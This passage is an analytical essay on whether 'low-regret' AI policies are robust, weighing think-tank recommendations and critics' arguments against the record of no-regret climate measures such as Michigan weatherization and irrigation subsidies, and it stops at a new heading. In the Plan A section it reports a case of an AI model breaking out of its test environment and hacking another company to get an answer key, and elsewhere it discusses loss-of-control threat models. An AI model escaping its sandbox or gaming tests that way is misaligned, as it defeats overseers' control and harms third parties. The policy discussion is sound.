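*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, makes 23 "low-regret" recommendations about AI systems that do the research needed to build better AI systems. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, repeated the label in his newsletter, *Import AI 468* (2026), and added that the recommendations would give countries, especially the United States, more options.

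The Institute for Progress found good evidence that companies are automating AI research, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. AI company employees had proposed "pacing" automated research in an open letter. In a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that this would do more good than harm.

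They still want the government to prepare, partly because the possible harms are serious and a good response takes time to plan. They also fear that a public backlash against AI could produce crude measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. This second reason matters most for the low-regret claim, because a backlash could happen even if automated research proved safe, and preparation would then protect the country from bad regulation.

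The Institute sets five criteria. A measure should:

1. target only AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
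5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The recommendations fall into seven areas:

| Area | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Sharing of research data by companies; laws on incident reports and whistleblowers |
| Government capacity | 3 | A bigger budget for CAISI; more intelligence on Chinese AI |
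| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for a sudden jump in AI's abilities |
| Verification | 6 | Technology for checking how others use their AI chips |
| Resilience | 2 | Repair of software flaws; screening of DNA orders |
| US lead over China | 7 | Export controls; protection against theft; more electricity and data centres |
| Diplomacy | 2 | Talks with China; joint work by national AI institutes |

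The third criterion is the closest to "low-regret", but it is lenient because the word "or" lets an expensive measure pass if it has clear benefits, even if they are smaller than its cost. Like the oldest meaning of "no-regret", the criterion also leaves out the case where the danger is real.

Much of the list would pass a stricter test. Repairing software flaws protects against human hackers as well as AI. The guidelines would cost little to write, and the Institute doesn't ask the government or companies to commit to following them.

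Verification is a bigger financial risk. Governments that agree to limit dangerous AI research will want to check each other's compliance without exposing company secrets. One idea is to attach power meters to data centres, because training a model and running a finished one use electricity in different patterns. The Institute says barely 50 people in the world work on such technology, and none of it is mature. If no government ever wants an agreement, most of the money would be wasted, but an ideal cluster of chips for testing prototypes might cost only tens of millions of dollars. If an agreement suddenly becomes urgent and the technology isn't ready, governments may have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut data centres down. The possible loss is small enough for verification to count as low-regret.

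### Export controls and data centres

The largest group of recommendations is meant to extend the US lead over China. The Institute wants tighter export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. It also wants to stop smuggling and close a gap that lets Chinese companies rent the best American chips through cloud services.

The authors defend these controls as a way to gain time. They estimate that US companies have about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, and that this keeps American models about eight months ahead. Tighter controls could raise the ratio to well over 100 and add several months to the lead. The US could use the time to build defences, and would have more leverage in negotiations. American companies could also move computing power from automated research to safety work without falling behind. The authors add that chips are scarce, so each one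 sold to China leaves fewer for American organisations.

Someone who thinks AI is a mirage would see export controls as sacrificing sales and relations with China for a lead of little value. People who see AI as a normal technology would also doubt that a lead of a few more months matters much, because they expect the gains to come from using AI widely over decades. People who fear overregulation are divided, because the controls restrict trade but also hold back a rival.

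People who fear loss of control could take either side. A longer lead helps them only if companies spend the extra time on safety, which nothing on the list requires. The controls might also convince China that it is in a race, which would make it harder to reach the kind of agreement the Institute's diplomatic recommendations are meant to prepare for.

Export controls fit some of the Institute's own criteria poorly. They don't target only the activities that could cause irreversible harm, because they affect both a Chinese laboratory doing dangerous research and a Chinese hospital that wants AI to read its scans. They slow the spread of AI in China, although the authors argue that better tracking of chips would allow more exports to friendly countries. They also penalise the more cautious country unless that country is the United States.

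The benefit may not last long either. The Institute notes that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the computing power could match today's best model in about a year. If someone stole the model, the lead would end much sooner.

The Institute also wants Congress to speed up the construction of data centres, power stations and transmission lines. This resembles a classic no-regrets measure because electricity is useful whatever happens to AI. However, utilities might build for AI customers who never arrive. The Institute would protect other customers by making developers pay for the power and grid connections they need and contribute to an insurance pool. Communities could choose to host special industrial zones in return for guaranteed benefits such as tax revenue or school funding.

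Many Americans would still see faster construction as a drawback. The Institute itself cites a Gallup poll in which a large majority opposed an AI data centre in their area, and reports that 14 states are considering a moratorium. It also proposes streamlining environmental and historic preservation laws, which would be a loss to people who value the current protections.

People who fear loss of control have a more serious objection. According to the Institute, leading AI companies now use more computing power to develop their next models than to serve customers. So new data centres would probably speed up the research that the Institute considers potentially dangerous. The authors reply that blocking construction would help America's rivals and weaken its position in talks about these risks. That reply depends on believing the world is safer with the United States ahead. Someone who doesn't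 believe this would regret the new data centres most if AI turned out to be dangerous.

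## Three arguments that these policies are not robust

A reporting duty or a required test is low-regret only if it stays small, works roughly as lawmakers intended and doesn't prevent a better policy later. Critics doubt that these conditions will hold, but for incompatible reasons. Some think that regulating AI developers puts the safeguards in the wrong place. Others expect light rules to last, grow and protect the biggest companies. Still others think the danger is so close that modest measures waste the time that is left.

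### Rules that depend on one chokepoint

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the "normal technology" view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use phishing to show the limits of rules for developers. Someone who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password can ask an AI model to summarise the employee's public profile, then to write a friendly, persuasive email. Each request is harmless on its own, and only the attacker knows how the results will be used together, so the model can't reliably refuse. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong in the systems and organisations that attackers target, rather than in the model.

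"AI as Normal Technology" is most critical of "nonproliferation", its term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download. It argues that these limits need ever stricter enforcement because the know-how is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also make society rely on a few models, and a flaw in a dominant model could expose every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. If someone steals such a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the limits stop working and society may have few other defences.

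In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) had asked whether AI is a normal technology at all, and they took him to support "extraordinary" limits on what companies may release. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses the normal process of making law. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Restrictions can therefore provide a few months' delay, and Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should use that time to strengthen defences.

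A reporting duty is hardly extraordinary by these criteria if a legislature passes it and companies can still release what they like. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary pre-release tests fairly low on the scale, and say that good tests could give defenders time to prepare. A licence required to release a model ranks much higher.

The first essay sorts resilience policies into four groups:

| Group | Examples | When it should help |
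|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | In every future |
| Building knowledge and capacity | Research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI, technical experts in government | In every future |
| Protecting against specific harms | Early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, AI tools for defenders | In every future |
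| Spreading AI and control over it | More competition, open models, several regulators instead of one | If AI is a normal technology |

Narayanan and Kapoor call every group except the last "no regret". They admit that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) harder to control. They would still pursue those policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

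The best-known critics of AI safety policy endorse much of what its advocates call low-regret, including transparency requirements, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but not compute rules. They warn that monitoring the data centres where companies train models becomes less practical as training gets cheaper.

Kapoor and Narayanan also use "no regret" loosely. They explain why each policy would do some good in every future, but they don't weigh that good against the policy's cost. Supporting newspapers and reshaping labour markets could be expensive, and someone who fears overregulation would consider parts of that work harmful. They say resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but somebody has to pay for safer hospitals, power grids and town halls. They concede that the US government is bad at this kind of work, because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among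 many agencies. A defence spread across thousands of institutions has no single point of failure, but it works only if most of them do their part.

### What resilience assumes about the attacker

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly surpass humans. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. After that, arguments from the history of electricity would no longer apply.

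The AI Futures Project doubts that society will adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that hospitals and courts take decades to adopt new prediction software. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast adoption happens, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The study shows that people readily consult AI, but it is weaker evidence that they will let AI act without supervision, which matters most for loss of control.

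Its objection to resilience is more fundamental. Phishing filters work because the defender knows the filter isn't secretly on the attacker's side, and because few attackers will spend a government's resources on one victim. An intelligence agency can't assume either, so it also checks the loyalty of its own staff. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent AI with aims of its own would be the kind of opponent an intelligence agency faces. If the defender's AI has such aims too, giving defenders more AI doesn't help.

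Narayanan and Kapoor consider this danger speculative, meaning that research might still show that the true risk is zero. They think an AI system has to prove reliable in low-stakes tasks before anyone trusts it with high-stakes ones. The AI Futures Project responds that an AI chatbot on a major website called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update and was soon back in service. It also compares Narayanan and Kapoor to commentators who thought in March 2020 that a global pandemic was too uncertain to plan for.

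Which side has the better argument depends on the threat. Filters, software repairs and DNA screening help against people who misuse AI, whatever model they use, so Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case for that threat. If the threat is the AI system itself, those defences may fail together. Measures that prepare for both threats are therefore easier to defend than measures that bet on one. Open models are such a bet because they spread defensive tools in one future and dangerous abilities in another, so they fail the strict definition of no-regret.

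The two groups agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", and lists transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation among the policies both support. In November 2025 the two groups published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had added auditing and legal protection for safety researchers to the areas of agreement, but noted that the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of them.

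### Light rules that last, grow and favour the largest companies

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies. He also proposed a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model may help develop the next one, and government authority to block training or releases. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

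If complying with a rule costs every developer $2 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion loses 0.01% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million loses 20%. The large company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing to improve safety, because it keeps rivals out.

People who disagree with Sacks about almost everything else share some of this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favours regulation and thinks Trump is foolish to say none is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. A company's motives don't settle the matter, since Amodei may sincerely fear the technology and still run a company that would gain from the rules.

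Sacks was attacking a burdensome package of audits, resident evaluators and a waiting period, which cost far more than a form that about five companies fill in. His objection applies to modest policies only if they have high fixed costs or turn into more burdensome ones.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks's preferred alternative is product liability. Liability costs a careful company little until something goes wrong, and no official has to approve a model in advance. But used alone, it would give companies more reason to avoid writing down the dangers of their own products, an incentive that Casper and colleagues describe.

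Kapoor and Narayanan make a more careful case that government powers over AI would grow. Governments built the system for controlling nuclear weapons once, around the physical bottleneck of enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and other digital technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses will follow it. Powers created for AI would therefore have to expand as models spread, and the next technology would bring demands for similar powers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say where they would stop, including whether they would restrict open-weight models or the movement of researchers between countries. If supporters can't name a limit, Kapoor and Narayanan think it reasonable to expect the demands to keep growing.

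Their historical examples are more mixed than this warning suggests. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, until court rulings and executive action reversed those restrictions. But the surveillance powers that followed terrorist attacks with dynamite helped create a lasting apparatus at the FBI. So new powers sometimes shrink, but people may have to fight them in court for years first, which is a real harm if the hazard proves imaginary.

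Rules can also do harm by failing to adapt. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, regulation tends to lock in the categories that lawmakers had in mind. A law might label all uses of AI in insurance "high-risk", although reading a scanned form is far less consequential than rejecting a claim. Another might recognise only automated and human decisions, which would discourage companies from trying better forms of supervision that fall in between. They use these examples to argue for flexible rules, not against having rules.

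A disagreement about values underlies the dispute about growth. Winter and Bullock see it as a benefit that governments could regulate AI quickly if danger appeared, while people who fear overregulation see it as a drawback. Officials could use a register of frontier developers to identify whom to warn about a newly discovered flaw, but also whom to license. Estimating the paperwork can't settle whether that is good or bad.

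### Exemptions and expiry dates

Lawmakers can solve much of the fixed-cost problem by exempting small companies. If the rule in the example applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, its $2 million cost would always be less than 0.4% of a company's revenue. A compute threshold has a similar effect, because customising an existing model usually takes much less compute than training a frontier model. The AI Futures Project says that most attempts at AI safety regulation have included exceptions to protect open-source projects.

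An exemption that makes a rule low-regret for start-ups can also make it less useful if misuse turns out to be a serious problem. A company just below the limit has a reason to stay there, or to split its work so that no part exceeds it. VandeHei and Allen point out that the small models Sacks wants to protect also worry safety advocates, because people can download some of them and customise them in ways that leave few safeguards.

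If a law has an expiry date, its supporters must assemble a majority to renew it, rather than its opponents having to assemble one to repeal it. The supporters also need evidence that the rule has been useful. If AI fell far short of expectations, the rule would probably lapse, and society would have paid only a few years of compliance costs. But lawmakers can widen a rule when they renew it, so an expiry date is better at preventing a rule from persisting through inertia than at preventing it from expanding. A useful rule could also lapse because Congress was busy. Both devices make a light rule much easier to defend, provided that legislators write them into the law at the start.

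### Danger too near for small steps

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's *AI 2040* announcement presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says that proposals to regulate a little more or a little less "won't be enough", because events may move too fast and because nobody has worked out what the rules should achieve.

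Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if companies and countries keep racing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) reports that he cites a case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company to look for an answer key. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. It reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability.

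Plan A begins with a deal between the United States and China that neither side has to trust the other to keep. They would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records and power use, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that inspectors from both countries can audit. Alexander reports the project's estimates that this would account for at least 98.5% of chips, and that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The two governments would then raise a shared limit on AI's abilities step by step, and pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. They would use those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

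The other main element is "total research transparency", which Cotra (2026) describes in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Everyone could see roughly anything an AI researcher can see, such as training code or experimental results, but the models themselves would stay locked away. Outsiders would no longer need to guess in advance which facts matter, and competitors could point out a dangerous practice as soon as it began.

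A modest arrangement delivers much less, as Cotra's own experience shows. She works at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In May 2026, METR published a report on loss-of-control risk at four leading companies. The companies cooperated voluntarily and provided useful information, but METR had to show that every question had an obvious link to that risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe how it trains its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they wanted from the published text. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss the full material.

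By Plan A's standards, a reporting rule is too weak and too slow. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, a law that takes two years to pass and two more to implement would take up all the time remaining.

Critics also disagree about what counts as modest. In the discussion below the announcement of *AI 2040*, one commenter puts the chance of extinction or a lasting loss of human control at 98% if the leading companies continue much as they have, and wants limits on researchers' freedom to share ideas. This commenter thinks Plan A does too little, because someone might discover a method efficient enough to run on limited hardware. Kokotajlo replies that such limits would damage public understanding of the risks. Alexander warns against going too slowly, since arms-control treaties tend to collapse. He writes that the nuclear deal with Iran "barely made it two years".

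### What governments can actually do

The usual reply is that Plan A is infeasible, so a regret calculation shouldn't include it. Cotra calls total research transparency a "very tall order". Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to disclose very valuable secrets, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system based on outside audits, which her organisation is developing.

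Recent events support the reply, but they also pose a problem for defenders of modest rules. Amodei first called for federal oversight on 12 September 2026, and other industry leaders backed him. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's appeal, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials had meanwhile begun to see AI executives as a political liability. If Congress won't pass even a light rule, being light gives a rule little advantage there. States can act without Congress, as California did with SB 53, but no state can sign an arms-control agreement with China.

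Political limits can also change suddenly. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real change happens in a crisis, and that whoever has a workable plan ready shapes what comes next. Even an ambitious plan then needs mundane preparation, such as locating chips, training auditors and testing the equipment that monitors data centres. *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares total transparency with a ban on AI research that uses a lot of computing power, and notes that governments could enforce the ban with compute declarations and physical inspections. Compute declarations closely resemble the reporting rules that people who fear imminent danger find inadequate.

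Someone who thinks danger is near can therefore support modest measures as preparation but oppose them as substitutes for strict limits. They would consider a reporting rule worth having only if it doesn't make strict limits much less likely.

### Questions of fact

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much freedom people should give up for protection against an uncertain danger. Evidence could narrow others:

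1. How have measures with the no-regret label performed in climate policy? If many proved costly or harmful, the label alone should reassure nobody.
2. Do rules age badly? Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper training to undermine any policy that depends on watching large data centres, while advocates think agencies can update their definitions in time.
3. Do safety tests make people too confident? A model that passes a narrow test may win more trust than it deserves, and then testing could increase the harm.
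4. Does anyone act on the information? Reports and disclosures cost money from the first day, but they protect people only if officials, companies or the public respond.
5. Do resilience and government expertise pay for themselves if no AI catastrophe happens? Narayanan and Kapoor assume that they do, and sceptical taxpayers will want to see the figures.
6. Do small steps lead to larger ones or displace them? People who fear overregulation expect escalation and people who fear imminent catastrophe expect complacency, so evidence for either pattern would weaken one objection and strengthen the other.

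## How no-regret climate measures have turned out

Climate planners have used the no-regret label for more than 30 years, long enough for many of the measures that carried it to succeed or fail. Reviews of adaptation projects have found harmful side effects in every type of measure they covered. Careful studies found that two popular measures, home insulation in Michigan and efficient irrigation in several countries, fell far short of what their supporters had promised, though nobody knows how typical such cases are.

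### A label that few researchers questioned

Preston and colleagues looked for rules of thumb that adaptation researchers repeat without checking. They searched Google Scholar for eight such ideas and judged whether each passage endorsed the idea, criticised it or did neither. They counted 71 endorsements of no-regret measures and 3 criticisms. Another of the ideas was that reacting to climate damage is worse than planning ahead, and half of the roughly 90 documents that took a position on it disagreed. Adaptation researchers were evidently willing to dispute a popular idea, but they rarely disputed the value of no-regret measures.

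These counts measure what people wrote, not how projects performed, and critics might be rare because the measures worked. Preston and colleagues still give reasons to doubt the label. A measure that suits every forecast tends to be cautious, so it soon reaches its limits and planners must follow it with something more ambitious. It also has opportunity costs, since a town that spends its flood budget on drains can't use that money to move a clinic off the flood plain. Anyone who calls the drains no-regret assumes that this loss is acceptable and that the people affected agree.

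Preston and colleagues still encourage planners to adopt no-regret measures. They cite a stricter standard from Patt and colleagues, who want planners to judge these measures by their more certain benefits, because the hope of reducing future vulnerability is not enough to make a measure no-regret.

### What the reviews found

According to *Adaptation Policy* (2015), a short summary of their work in Nature Climate Change, Dilling and colleagues reviewed more than 150 publications on natural hazards and climate adaptation. They counted a policy as no-regret if people considered it worthwhile regardless of climate change, which is the oldest of the label's three meanings. Many of the policies protected people from today's weather, but some increased their vulnerability in other ways.

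In Ghana, for example, people whose farming and fishing were at risk from climate change began to make charcoal as a second source of income. The income was useful whatever the climate did, so the choice passed the oldest test. But charcoal production gradually degraded the forest and put the same communities at greater risk, so it failed the stricter test, which covers every scenario.

The IPCC's 2022 assessment concluded with high confidence that evidence of maladaptation had increased across many sectors and regions since its previous assessment. It attributed this to planning that deals with one risk in isolation or looks only for short-term gains. For instance, putting out every wildfire damages ecosystems that depend on occasional fires. Maladaptation especially harms Indigenous peoples, ethnic minorities, poor households and informal settlements.

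The same assessment recommends "low-regret" actions, with very high confidence, as a way to minimise maladaptation. The two conclusions are compatible because the recommendation has conditions. The actions should keep options open and benefit several sectors, and planners should involve the people affected. A drain or a sea wall doesn't meet these conditions just because it is listed as low-regret.

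*Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation* (Reckien, Magnan and colleagues, 2023) used published case studies to score 24 types of adaptation on their effects on ecosystems, greenhouse gas emissions, wider social change, poor people, women and girls, and marginalised ethnic groups. A score of 1 means harm, 2 means a neutral or mixed effect, and 4 means a large benefit. The average was 2.3, slightly better than neutral, and every type had some harmful side effects.

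| Type of adaptation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Healthier diets and less food waste | 3.2 |
| Social safety nets | 2.8 |
| Building codes | 2.5 |
| Disaster early warning | 2.0 |
| Spatial planning | 1.8 |
| Insurance | 1.4 |
| Sea walls and other hard coastal protection | 1.0 |

Building codes, early warning and land-use planning were all on the IPCC's 2012 list of low-regrets measures, but here they score only close to neutral. The scoring puts them at a disadvantage because it leaves out cost and doesn't directly measure how much damage a measure prevents. It also gives modest measures lower scores by design, since a measure that deals with a single risk and changes nothing else in society gets a low mark for social change. Reckien and colleagues acknowledge that reporting biases affect the case studies, that many scores are missing and that averages hide local circumstances.

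Researchers also disagree about what counts as maladaptation. Higuera Roa, Walz and Nehren (2025), in *How to avoid the risk of maladaptation?*, reviewed 86 documents and found no universally accepted definition. An influential definition from 2010 covers actions meant to reduce climate vulnerability that harm other systems, sectors or social groups. A broader one from 2020 also covers measures that reduce climate risk at the expense of goals such as equity or poverty reduction. Under the broader definition, stricter building norms in Paris could be maladaptive because they would raise rents, even if they made nobody more vulnerable to the climate. Whether a measure is judged maladaptive also depends on how many years evaluators wait and on what would have happened without it.

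### Insulating homes in Michigan

Home energy efficiency was among the original no-regrets measures of the 1990s. In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) tested it with an experiment on about 30,000 low-income households in Michigan. The federal Weatherization Assistance Program offered these households about $5,000 of free improvements per home, mostly new furnaces, insulation and draught-proofing. The programme pays only for improvements that an engineering model predicts will save at least a dollar for each dollar spent.

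The researchers couldn't refuse anyone a federal benefit, so they chose a quarter of the households at random and encouraged them to apply. Their staff made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, and helped with the paperwork. Participation rose from under 1% to about 6%. Because the choice was random, the researchers could attribute any difference in energy use between the encouraged households and the rest to the extra homes that took part. For example, if the encouraged group used 1% less energy and an extra 5% of its homes had joined, the improvements must have cut energy use in those homes by 20%.

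The work cut the families' energy use by between 10 and 20%, which helped with their bills. But it cost about twice as much as the energy it saved, and the savings were about 30% of what the model had predicted. The model's predictions implied a return of about 12% a year over 16 years, but a household paying for the work itself would have lost 2.3% a year.

The return to society was worse, at −7.8% a year, even counting the benefits of lower emissions and cleaner air. Part of a household's bill pays for pipes and power lines, and when one household uses less energy, other customers have to cover more of that cost. The programme spent about $200 for each ton of carbon dioxide it avoided, while the US government then valued the damage from a ton at about $38. So the programme failed the IPCC's 1995 test even with the climate benefit included.

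A survey of indoor temperatures found no significant increase, so it did not support the idea that families had used their savings to keep their homes warmer. Fowlie and colleagues think the model was probably wrong, since it had overestimated how much gas the homes used before the work began. That would also explain why owners of similar homes had not already bought the improvements.

The main dispute is about health. The Department of Energy's own evaluation valued the deaths avoided at nearly $5,000 for a typical home, which would more than justify the programme. Fowlie and colleagues reject this estimate because it uses a series of assumptions to infer deaths avoided from a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention when the home was too cold or too hot. They add that the evaluation ignored the harm from higher radon and formaldehyde levels in sealed homes.

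The experiment covered poor households in one cold state during a rapid expansion of the programme, so other homes might do better. But there is some evidence that the problem is wider. Allcott and Greenstone separately studied home improvements for households of any income and found gas savings of 29% of the predicted amount.

### Irrigation that fails to save water

Irrigation takes 70% of the fresh water that people extract worldwide, and governments spend billions of dollars a year on equipment that wastes less of it. Grafton, Williams and colleagues, in *The paradox of irrigation efficiency*, a 2018 article in Science, explain why this rarely leaves more water for anyone else. Much of the water that a field "wastes" runs into a river or soaks down to an aquifer, where somebody else uses it. They give these typical figures:

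| Of every 100 litres applied | Surface irrigation | Drip irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Crops use | 50 | 90 |
| Evaporates or feeds weeds | 20 | 5 |
| Returns to rivers and aquifers | 30 | 5 |

Suppose a farmer's crops need 50 litres of water. The farmer applies 100 litres with surface irrigation but only about 56 with drip irrigation, a saving of about 44 litres. The region saves only about 17 litres, because the flow back to rivers and aquifers falls from 30 litres to about 3.

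The farmer can now use the spare water to irrigate more land or grow crops that need more water. If total use rises above about 74 litres, the region has less water than it did before the subsidy. Efficient equipment saves more where the runoff would have drained into the sea or salty groundwater, because nobody could have reused that water.

Grafton and colleagues describe several places where making irrigation more efficient went wrong. In Rajasthan, subsidies for drip irrigation raised farm incomes, but also increased the irrigated area and the total amount of water applied. In Idaho, more efficient irrigation reduced the water that soaked back into the Eastern Snake Plain Aquifer, which has declined by about 30% since the mid-1970s despite more rain and snow. Such policies benefit farmers at the expense of people and wildlife downstream. *Confronting the paradox of irrigation efficiency*,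 an Atlas of Science article by three of the researchers, describes them as in effect transferring water from one group of users to another.

In western Kansas, the state helped farmers buy nozzles that hang close to the crops and lose less water to wind and evaporation. According to California WaterBlog's *Paradox on the Plains* (2013), programmes paid up to 75% of the cost, and governments often promote such policies as benefiting everyone. Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014) studied the results in *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?* and found that farmers pumped more groundwater.

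A Kansas district later limited water use directly. From 2012 it allowed farmers 55 inches per acre over five years, about 20% less than they had been using. Slides on the farm-economics site AgManager.info report that groundwater use fell by 34%. This figure compares one district before and after the limit, so weather may explain some of the drop. The result still fits the advice of Grafton and colleagues that governments should cap extraction whenever they subsidise efficiency. It also fits a review of 13 countries by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which Policy Forum quotes as concluding that reductions in water consumption "will not come from the technology itself".

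The subsidy was politically easy because no farmer had to give anything up. A cap visibly hurts some people, so nobody would call it no-regret, but the subsidy did not achieve its purpose without one.

### The case for optimism

In *The Economics of Climate Adaptation Optimism*, Pielke summarises a 2026 preprint he wrote with Burgess and others. They argue that pessimistic accounts of adaptation "often invert reality". They say crop yields have risen in most regions while rates of death and damage from climate hazards have fallen, and they attribute most of the improvement to economic development and adaptation.

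They explain this partly by incentives. The costs and benefits of adaptation usually fall on the same people at about the same time, so a town that builds a bad drain soon notices and has a reason to fix it. They also warn that costly climate policies can backfire by slowing economic growth, since richer societies cope better with disasters. A precaution can therefore do hidden harm even if it works as planned.

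These trends are strong evidence that people can reduce their vulnerability, but weaker evidence about measures labelled no-regret. Burgess and colleagues define adaptation as any change that measurably improves an outcome that depends on the climate, whatever its purpose. This definition includes general poverty reduction but excludes projects that failed or made things worse. Deaths from disasters can also fall across a country while many projects waste money. An official choosing a project needs to know how that type of project performs, which a national trend can't show.

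### Why there is no failure rate

Nobody has a complete list of the measures that governments called no-regret, so nobody can say what share of them failed. Published cases can't reliably show this either, because researchers and agencies choose which projects to write about. Suppose governments adopt 1,000 measures and 100 fail, a failure rate of 10%. If researchers write up half of the failures but only 5% of the successes, they publish 50 failures and 45 successes, and the failure rate appears to be 53%. If agencies prefer good news and write up 5% of the failures and half of the successes, they publish 5 failures and 450 successes, and the rate appears to be about 1%.

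Better monitoring would help. The IPCC reports that most monitoring of adaptation covers planning and implementation, and that few projects track their results. Even perfect monitoring would not settle the disagreement about what counts as failure. The Michigan experiment avoids most of these problems because the researchers measured costs and savings against a randomly chosen comparison group, but it covers only one programme.

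The evidence is therefore better at showing how a no-regret measure can fail than how often it does.

### Five ways to fail

| Way of failing | What goes wrong | Climate example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cost | The measure costs more or achieves less than its supporters counted | Home insulation in Michigan |
| Lock-in to one forecast | Planners commit to an expected future and can't cheaply change course | Melbourne's large water-supply projects, which relied partly on forecasts of less rain |
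| False security | People take more risk because they feel protected | More people living on flood plains behind defences |
| Displacement of stronger action | A modest step weakens demand for a larger one | Planners who stop after a first easy measure |
| Harm shifted to others | One group's gain is another group's loss | Irrigation subsidies that leave less water downstream |

The evidence in this literature is strongest for hidden costs and shifted harm, which researchers have measured directly. It is weakest for displacement. Preston and colleagues warn about displacement, but they rely mostly on psychological research on how people respond to risk.

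These failures become visible in different circumstances. A hidden cost is a loss even if the hazard never comes, so an honest budget can reveal it early. Lock-in matters only if the forecast is wrong, and false security and displacement do most of their damage when a serious hazard arrives, so a measure can pass the oldest no-regret test for years before any of these three shows. An analyst who counts only the people the measure was meant to help can miss shifted harm in every scenario. Colombia, for example, has 1,484 hard structures along its coast, mostly to protect tourist areas, and Reckien and colleagues report that they have caused substantial erosion.

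A measure with a very low cost can be worthwhile even if it works much less well than expected. In the invented example of an AI reporting rule, the rule cost 1 in the low-risk world and reduced harm by 9 in the misuse world, for a net gain of 8. If, like the insulation in Michigan, it achieved only 30% of its expected benefit, the net gain would fall to 1.7. If its cost also turned out to be three times the estimate, it would become a net loss of 0.3. An advocate therefore needs good evidence that the rule's cost is low, but can be less certain about how well it works.

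### Where the comparison with AI is weak

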